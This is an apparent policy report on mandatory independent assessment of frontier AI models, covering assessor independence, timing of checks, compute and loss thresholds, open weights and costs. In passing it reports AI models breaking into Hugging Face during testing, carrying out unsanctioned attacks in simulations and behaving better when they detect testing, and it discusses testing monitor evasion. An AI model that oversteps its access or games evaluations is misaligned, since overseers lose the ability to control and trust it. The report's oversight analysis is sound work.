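OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

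Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

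Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety, and OpenAI may have good reasons for not describing what information was shared. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. An employee who sees a colleague lose their job after talking to METR, without knowing which rule the colleague broke, will probably say less to the next assessor. A legal mandate could reduce this uncertainty by stating what employees may tell an assessor and protecting them when they do. The assessor would then need its own duty of confidentiality, so that a developer could not object that its secrets were at risk.

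### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different rules make auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year and send the results to its regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a different system they tested with the regulator. For two years, they randomly assigned 240 plants to keep the old system and 233 to use a new one, which gave each plant a randomly chosen auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers also repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

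Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The same auditors reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

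This is unusually strong evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor matters, but the experiment changed several rules at once and can't show how much each contributed. Choosing and paying assessors centrally without checking their work might achieve much less. The regulator also already had the power to punish polluters, which gave plants a reason to clean up once the readings were honest. Honest reports about AI models might change less if nobody had the power to act on them.

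Frontier AI also has far fewer companies and assessors. Random assignment works well with hundreds of factories and dozens of interchangeable auditors, but a biosecurity specialist can't easily replace a team that studies deception. Repeat measurements should be easier to adopt for AI. A second team could rerun a random tenth of an assessor's tests and read the records of the rest. The assessor's overall judgment, which often matters most, would be much harder to check.

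### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, a new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, around 1,500 people did this work. Boeing paid and managed them, though they were supposed to act for the FAA, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

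The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as in the original design and act at lower speeds, but key FAA specialists did not learn of the change. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the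 consequences of reporting it.

Delegation alone did not cause the crashes. Boeing's engineers designed a system that trusted one sensor, and its managers wanted to avoid expensive pilot training while competing with Airbus. The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation can work. In this case, though, it removed a chance to catch the design mistake. Brundage and colleagues treat the disasters as a warning against too much self-certification and deference to the company. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the employees who act for it and barred manufacturers from interfering with their work.

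The embedded AI assessors are more independent than Boeing's delegated employees because they work for other organisations. For Canada, the Boeing case is mainly a lesson about the regulator. The FAA had the legal power to keep the 737 MAX on the ground but did not understand the software well enough to see why it should. A Canadian authority that only received assessors' reports would be in the same position, especially if a developer changed a model's tools or safeguards after the assessment without telling anyone.

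### Whether there are enough assessors

The same few assessors work with several developers. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Working for several developers makes METR less dependent on any one of them. But if its methods miss a risk, all of them could be falsely reassured. A regulator that wanted to disqualify METR would also have trouble replacing it.

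As a rough estimate, the twelve companies with safety frameworks would need 144 assessors if each needed two teams of six throughout the year. That is a tiny workforce compared with financial auditing, but the assessors must understand frontier models well enough to catch the developers' own mistakes, and the developers can pay them more. The White House Accord's end-of-year deadline for hiring auditors adds to the competition for them.

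Money seems to be less of a problem, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than the Canadian institute's original five-year budget. A newer organisation would have to build a reputation before it could attract such funding, and might need fees from developers until then.

Assessors also need good security, because they hold several developers' secrets. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. A law that quickly created dozens of small assessors could give thieves many targets that are easier to breach than the developers.

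### Public institutes and private assessors

A public institute does not need developers' fees, which removes one source of pressure. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, even though the finding reflected badly on OpenAI. But AISI needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A statute could solve this by giving the institute a right of access.

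Public institutes also answer to politicians. In 2025 the US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and gave it a new emphasis on helping American industry. A Canadian institute might come under pressure when assessing Cohere, which the government funds and promotes. It would be better protected if its head had a fixed term and could publish findings without a minister's approval.

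Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and that private auditing avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. Governments would set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business from this plan. The argument about expertise is still good, and the FAA's experience supports it, but that experience also shows that a supervisor without its own experts will end up believing what the company tells it.

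A public authority could therefore choose and pay private assessors, as in Gujarat, and keep enough technical staff to repeat some of their work. It could collect the money from developers, so that taxpayers would not bear the cost and assessors would not have to please the developers they assessed to get paid. An assessor might still go easy on a developer in the hope of a job there. A mandatory waiting period before taking such a job would help, but it would also discourage some of the few qualified people from becoming assessors.

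## Whether to assess before training, internal use or release

Even a fully independent assessor is little help if the law requires the assessment too late. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published measurements of three unreleased models from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that Anthropic already uses its most capable system internally. A law that required assessment only before release would not yet apply to that system.

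The table lists four ways that Heron, the hypothetical Californian model, might cause harm, and shows what an assessor could do about each before training, before internal use and before release.

| What goes wrong | Check before training | Check before internal deployment | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights in the last week of training | Could require better security | Too late | Too late |
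| An engineer uses Heron to spy on a rival company | Could require a plan to log staff use | Could test whether the logging works | Too late |
| A Heron agent breaks into a hospital during a coding job | Could require a plan to contain agents | Could test the agent and the monitoring | Too late |
| A customer uses Heron to write malware | Has only forecasts to go on | Could measure Heron's hacking skill | Could test the finished filters |

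### Before training

At this stage an assessor can judge only the developer's forecasts, its security and its plan for when to stop.

Capability forecasts are the weakest part of an assessment done before training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects coming models to have "further transformative capabilities", but wrote "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and said OpenAI may not be testing for them today (quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026). An outside assessor with a few weeks and a written plan is unlikely to predict them better.

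Security is much easier to judge in advance, and it has to be ready early because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Anthropic made a check of this kind when it recently decided to delay training its next model. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company had decided that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. Anthropic judged itself, but an outside assessor could have examined the same security arrangements.

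A plan for when to pause training can make up for some of the uncertainty in the forecasts. Belfield suggests testing models during training as well as afterwards. Heron's developer, for example, might promise to test the model at four points during training and pause if its hacking score was much higher than predicted. The assessor could criticise this plan before training began and later check whether the developer had followed it.

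### Before internal deployment

Once the model exists, an assessor can give it a practice network to attack, find out which employees can run it without filters, and plant records of bad behaviour in the logs to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests also tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements would help an assessor estimate how much an agent could do before anyone intervened.

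Proposals for approval regimes often leave out internal use. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers separate approvals for training a model, publishing its weights and offering it through an API. It compares this with American nuclear regulation, which requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. But under these AI approvals, a developer could train a model with approval and then use it internally for a year without needing another.

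It is also hard to say when internal deployment begins. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a check required only when staff started relying on a model would have come after the accident. The law could instead require a review of the developer's containment before a new model first runs with tools or any connection to outside systems. The fuller assessment needs test results, so it would come later, before the model started ordinary work.

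#### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has begun a limited experiment with delaying internal use. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The promise covers only that kind of research, so a new model could still do other work, or escape from a test, during those 14 days.

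Two weeks is too short for most of the outside assessments done so far. A METR staff member needed three weeks to attack part of one monitoring system at Anthropic, and Transluce's narrow review at OpenAI is due to take six. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Sixty days would be enough for either exercise, and just enough for an eight-week biology trial. But a wait improves safety only if someone uses the time to examine the model and can extend the wait if the results are bad.

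It would not slow self-improvement much either. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and supposes that AI will reach the level he fears after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Six of the longer waits would total 12 to 18 months, but the real delay would be shorter because older models could continue the research during each wait.

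### Before release

An assessor has the most evidence just before release, when the filters are finished and there may be months of records of how the model behaved in internal use. Those records are especially valuable because the model may have behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. But by then the company may have promised the model to customers, and any harm from internal use has already happened.

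If Parliament could require only one full assessment, the best time would probably be before internal deployment, the earliest point at which there is a model to test. Much of the evidence would still be useful at release, when assessors could concentrate on the filters and anything that had changed. Before training, a review of security and the plan to stop would be enough for most purposes. Anyone who thinks, as Connor Leahy does, that the next model might be impossible to control would reasonably want approval before training as well.

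### Introducing the checks in phases

Belfield would phase in the duties. At first, a developer would only have to notify the government before a large training run. As models became more capable and the risks grew, the regulator would start to require a risk assessment, which outside assessors would either comment on or carry out. Later, it could also require approval. Belfield argues that an assessment would add little work because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully.

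Other duties would tighten in a similar way. Developers would first describe their security to the government and later have to meet fixed standards. They would first share their own test results, then let independent bodies test their models, and eventually need permission to release the riskiest ones.

Owners of large data centres would have to report them, so that nobody could train a frontier model in secret. Auditors could later check the reports by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. The challenges would not reveal what a chip was computing, but a late reply might mean it was busy with an undeclared training run and could lead to an inspection. Belfield would enforce these rules by letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate the chips they need.

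Advance notice would be useful even if Parliament never went further, because it would give a regulator time to find assessors, who are scarce. But Belfield does not set dates for the later phases. If a regulator spent two years only receiving notices, models would be far more capable by the time it could demand its first assessment. Parliament could avoid this by setting a date for each phase in the statute.

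### Which models the law would cover

The usual trigger for an assessment before training is a compute threshold, because nobody can yet measure what the model can do, but the developer knows roughly how much computation training will use. A threshold also exempts small companies, as long as frontier models require more computation than those companies can afford.

Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that significant algorithmic improvements would make his proposals "much less motivating", and there have since been such improvements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a commenter there points out that the largest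 models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. A law that covered only models above 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the American state laws, could therefore miss some of the world's leading models.

Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said relying on that threshold had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). His claim is weaker evidence, because the models were OpenAI's and he said Anthropic does not know how much computation other developers use. He defended Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for large developers, though he expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

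The lower threshold would cover models no better than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which is now far behind the frontier. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. He expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it applied to only a few systems. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations in just over two years. A fixed threshold therefore cannot exclude old models and still cover more capable new ones that use the same amount of computation.

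The law could instead base the duty to assess on measured capability. Developers already use this approach in their safety frameworks, naming abilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use biological or nuclear weapons. This approach addresses the danger directly, but someone has to test the model first, and a developer could try to avoid the duty by testing badly.

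A third option is to cover every developer whose revenue or research spending exceeds a set amount. Both are easy to check before training, and better algorithms don't change them. But this rule could miss a dangerous model that a small company builds with an efficient method, and it would cover many harmless models trained by large companies. The table applies each trigger to four invented models.

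| Model | Above 10²⁶ operations? | Above 10²⁵? | Dangerous capability? | Revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, 6 × 10²⁵ operations, from a company earning $20 billion | No | Yes | Yes, after testing | Yes |
| Equally capable model, also 6 × 10²⁵, from a start-up earning $50 million | No | Yes | Yes, after testing | No |
| Small model for designing viruses, 10²⁴ operations, from the same start-up | No | No | Yes, if someone tests it | No |
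| Mediocre chatbot, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, from the large company | No | Yes | No | Yes |

It is best to use different triggers for different duties. Company size is a good trigger for duties that concern the whole company, such as good security and advance notice of training runs. A low compute threshold could extend the duty to give notice to ambitious start-ups. Once a model exists, a short set of capability tests could decide whether it needs a full assessment, so mediocre chatbots would not need one. Specialised biological tools, such as the virus model, would still need a separate rule.

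Whoever sets the thresholds will have to change them often. Mark and Scher warn that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and a Canadian regulator that took two years to amend a threshold would have the same problem.

### OpenAI's yardstick of text prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed in November measuring instead how well a model predicts text before post-training. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally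 likely tokens each time.

Pachocki expects important new capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. Loss is a useful measure because a developer can track it during training and stop before it crosses the limit. It also reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations does not.

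OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently been falling much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.90 to 0.69 would take more than nine years at the old rate and about 16 months at the new one. However, OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the change is partly an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

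Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good work. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Faisal reports that Kaplan concluded a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

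Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. A limit on pre-training alone would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

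Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Two companies' models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second company seems to have reached Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a limit sooner if it weren't adjusted for this difference. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct it if both companies used the same passage.

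Kaplan would combine loss with a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would verify the figures. Kaplan and Pachocki both work for companies that any limit would bind, but Kaplan's numbers make a convincing case against using loss alone. A very low loss is still good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss is not good evidence that it is weak. A regulator could therefore safely require an assessment because of a low loss, but should never waive one because of a high loss.

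### Updates after release

Developers keep changing a model after release, for example by training it further, connecting it to new tools or loosening a filter that annoys customers. Requiring a full assessment for every change would lead them to delay useful fixes. But if no change required one, a company could have a limited version assessed and then add capabilities.

One solution is to require a new assessment when a model's capability has risen by a set amount since the last version that assessors examined. Faisal reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. If the law required a new assessment after a rise of eight points over the previous version, neither the second model nor the third would need one. If the rise were instead measured from the last assessed version, and that was the first model, the third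 would need a new assessment because it scored ten points higher.

Capability scores would not reflect every important change. Removing a model's filter makes the model easier to misuse without changing its score, and connecting it to a bank's payment system makes its mistakes more harmful. The rules could require developers to notify the regulator before making such changes. Urgent repairs need an exception, so that a company that finds a flaw in its safeguards can fix it at once and report the change afterwards.

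### Open-weight models

If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot change or recall the model after release, so measures that depend on later fixes do not work. Assessors should ignore any filter or refusal that users can remove, and test what the model can do after a skilled person has spent some time and money retraining it. They also have to allow for future improvements in tools, because people may still be using the same weights years later.

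A regulator could reasonably approve a model for sale as a service but not allow the developer to publish its weights. Suppose Heron is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, but its filters and the company's monitoring stop nearly everyone who tries to exploit this. Selling access might be acceptable, but publishing the weights would give the same skill to any extortion gang that wanted it. Mark and Scher's separate approvals for API access and for weights would allow for this difference. Because publishing weights cannot be undone, a regulator could also require the developer to offer the model as a service for some months first, so that assessors could see how people misused it.

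Open weights also have safety benefits. Independent researchers can study an open-weight model without asking its developer. And if an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another prevents little harm. The assessor should therefore ask how much publishing the weights would add to what criminals can already get. Banning all open-weight models above a compute threshold would be simpler, but it would block harmless releases as well as dangerous ones.

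## What a legal requirement would cost

When a frontier model is checked before internal use and again before release, the developer pays for the tests and its customers wait longer for the model. A small developer may struggle to pay for tests that a large one can easily afford, and Canada could lose investment or get new models later than other countries. These four burdens differ enormously in size. The price of the tests is the easiest to estimate and probably the smallest.

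### The price of an assessment

Brundage and colleagues give the best published cost estimates, which they call loose and very uncertain. At level 1 of their assurance scale, an assessment lasting a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Level 2 might cost $1 million or more, and the continuous checks at levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. The contributors who work for evaluators know the prices but have some reason to make them look affordable.

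Developers spend far more than this on training models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for this year's frontier training programmes and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. A $1 million assessment would add about 0.3% to the cost of a $300 million model. Belfield also expected compliance to be cheap, partly because he thought companies would do only one or two frontier training runs a year. Developers now release models more often than that. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 11 weeks apart. But even six $1 million assessments a year would cost a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue only 0.03% of that revenue.

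The developer's own staff also have to collect documents and answer questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed American rule, would have made developers report to the government every quarter. The bureau expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across the 15 or fewer companies affected. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours each for 15 companies. Industry groups said the official figure was much too low. Rinehart asked three AI models for estimates, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year.

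None of these figures is strong evidence, because the American rule did not require outside testing and a chatbot's estimate of office work is a guess. But 1,140 hours at $200 an hour would cost only $228,000, so the official figure could be several times too low without changing the conclusion for a large developer.

A much more alarming estimate, often cited in debates about the EU's AI Act, is that compliance could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces it to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats it alongside another estimate, of up to €400,000 per system. The two figures match only for a system that costs about €2.4 million. For a $300 million model, 17% would be $51 million, more than a hundred times the other estimate. The 17% figure also predates the EU's duties for general-purpose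 models, so it is a poor guide to the cost of assessing such a model.

Developers also worry about exposing their secrets to outsiders. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. They trained small neural networks to do three auditing tasks. More queries and computing power helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups equally. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive in detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answers with false ones. The auditor needed some internal access to detect lies by language models, but more of it added little.

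A regulator could therefore sometimes protect a developer's secrets by paying for more tests, but probably not when it suspects the developer of cheating. Most of the models in the experiments were tiny, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the results do not show how much access an auditor would need to a frontier model.

### How long customers would wait

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the published lengths of outside tests, collected with help from Claude. Britain's AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three weeks testing it. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of systemic risk.

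These tests may not have delayed the releases, because developers can prepare a launch while outsiders test the model. If assessors need 20 business days and the developer needs 15 to finish its filters, the release is delayed by five business days. But some of the tests were too short. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to develop would have taken significant time. A mandate that gave assessors enough time would probably delay releases more than current practice does.

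A shortage of assessors could lengthen the wait. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators postponed the bill's proposed audits to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

GPT-5.6 is the best real example of a government check delaying a release. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The public got the model on 9 July, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (The News International, 2026) dates the restricted release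 to mid-June, so most customers waited a little over three weeks.

That was a voluntary review arranged in a hurry. A statute with published standards and a deadline might work faster, though one that required much deeper tests might be slower. In either case, customers could still use GPT-5.5, which had been out since April, so they would lose only part of the new model's value while they waited. If a business would gain $100 a month from a new model and already gains $80 from the old one, a month's delay costs it $20. OpenAI might lose much more, but some of its lost sales would go to rivals and so would not be a loss to society as a whole.

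### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which seems to offer a direct measure of how far caution sets a developer back. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

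In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. Restricting that research would have a larger effect. The group estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months.

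Neither six weeks nor two to three days measures the burden of a mandate. Anthropic was not waiting for an assessor during the six weeks, and it may be able to make up some of the time before release. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might be using the computers for post-training, as part of its normal cycle. If so, the delay has set the company back very little.

The AI Futures Project estimates a delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which the group considers a small benefit because it wants them to arrive later. The estimate does not include what patients, businesses or researchers lose by waiting for a useful model. A mandate might delay a product by a month without delaying dangerous capabilities at all, if the developer kept improving the model internally while assessors tested it.

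### When the benefits exceed the costs

A mandate is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than what it costs:

*p* × *s* × *H* > *B* × *d* + *C*

Here *p* is the probability that a model causes severe harm without the mandate, *s* is the share of that risk the mandate removes, and *H* is the size of the harm. On the other side, *B* is the benefit society loses per day of delay, *d* is the number of days, and *C* is the cost of compliance.

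The numbers in this example are invented. A model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the mandate removes 10% of that risk, so it prevents $100 million in expected harm. The mandate also delays the model by 20 days, which costs society $4 million a day, and compliance costs another $5 million. The total cost is $85 million, so the benefit exceeds the cost by $15 million. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

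| Change | Expected harm prevented | Total cost | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $85 million | Yes |
| Compliance cost doubles to $10 million | $100 million | $90 million | Yes |
| Delay rises to 30 days | $100 million | $125 million | No |
| Probability of disaster falls to 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $85 million | No |

Compliance costs would have to quadruple to change whether the mandate is worthwhile, but ten more days of delay would be enough, which is a good reason to give assessors deadlines and let them start early. The probability of disaster matters most, because people disagree about it so much. In this example, the mandate breaks even if that probability is about 1 in 1,200. Someone who thinks the real risk is 1 in 100 will find the mandate clearly worthwhile, and someone who thinks it is 1 in a million will find it absurd, even if they agree on every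 other number.

The share of the risk that a mandate would remove is almost as uncertain, and a Canadian mandate might remove very little. If a developer sold the model everywhere else while Canadians waited, criminals abroad could still use it to attack Canada. Suppose Canada accounts for 2% of the daily benefit, or $80,000 a day. A 20-day delay in Canada alone would cost $1.6 million and compliance would cost $5 million, for a total of $6.6 million. If the assessment removed only 0.1% of the worldwide risk, it would prevent $1 million in expected harm, which is less than it cost. But if the Canadian assessors found a fault and the developer fixed it in every country, the assessment could prevent far more harm than it cost.

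The calculation treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain smaller one. People who buy fire insurance don't, since on average they pay more than they get back. Anyone who would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe should accept a mandate that costs slightly more than its expected benefit.

### What slow drug approval has cost

The best evidence of harm from delay comes from medicine. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in a 2008 study that faster access to new drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that people lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved in that period and later withdrew for safety reasons.

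Slow approval therefore probably caused more deaths than it prevented. Regulators may not notice these deaths, because a patient injured by a bad drug can complain to them, while nobody knows which patients would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. The American reform also shows that delay depends partly on staffing and that industry fees can pay for more reviewers.

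But Philipson's study compared faster reviews with slower ones and did not estimate what would have happened with no review. The case of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, gives some indication. Canada allowed its sale in 1961, while an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence and never approved it. Thalidomide injured more than 100 babies in Canada but fewer than 20 in the United States, which had ten times as many people.

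The drug figures also don't transfer directly to AI. A patient with an untreated cancer may have no alternative to a new drug, while most people waiting for a new model already have a slightly worse one. Most proposed AI assessments would take weeks instead of a year. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it before regulators withdraw it, but a single AI disaster could outweigh the benefits of many good releases, so it is risky to judge an AI mandate by a few years without a disaster.

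### Cohere and smaller companies

A fixed cost weighs most heavily on the companies with the least revenue, and large developers might welcome it for that reason. Cohere had annual recurring revenue of about US$240 million at the end of 2025. A $1 million assessment would take about 0.4% of that, compared with 0.005% for a developer earning $20 billion. Cohere could afford the assessment, but it would also have to divert engineers from a much smaller staff, and a month's delay could lose it a contract.

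If Parliament copied the revenue threshold that Cooley describes in the Illinois law, Cohere would be exempt from the audit unless its revenue has more than doubled since then. The exemption would protect the company but leave Canada's leading developer without an outside check. Cohere promised third-party audits when it signed the voluntary code, and if it keeps that promise, a mandate would add little to its costs. A favourable report might help Cohere sell to banks and governments.

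Most Canadian start-ups would not need an assessment because they do not train frontier models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs around $100 million. It considers also covering companies that retrain someone else's model using more than 15% of the original computation, which would cost over $15 million at that scale. A start-up that adapts a foreign model to read legal contracts would spend far less than that. A lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations could affect more companies. If the cost falls in proportion, training at that level would cost about $10 million, and a $1 million assessment would add 10% to that.

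For start-ups that build on foreign models, the bigger danger is getting those models late. If a Toronto company had to wait two months for a model that its rival in Boston could already use, it might permanently lose customers. Exempting the start-up from the law would not help, because the delay would come from its supplier.

### Investment and late access

No known study estimates how much investment Canada would lose under a frontier assessment law. Osler warns that burdensome rules could drive AI development abroad but gives no figure. The loss would depend heavily on which models the law covered. If it applied to any model trained in Canada, a company could avoid it by training elsewhere, but moving a laboratory or data centre abroad would not help if the law applied to any model offered to Canadians.

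Late access is easier to document. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but did not launch it in Canada until February 2024. Anthropic opened Claude to the American public in July 2023 and to Canadians in June 2024. AIDA was before Parliament for much of this time, and Google was also in a dispute over a Canadian law on payments to news publishers. Barry Sookman's warning that companies launch later in Canada is therefore realistic. But these delays happened with no Canadian AI law in force, so rejecting a mandate would not guarantee that Canadians get new models on time.

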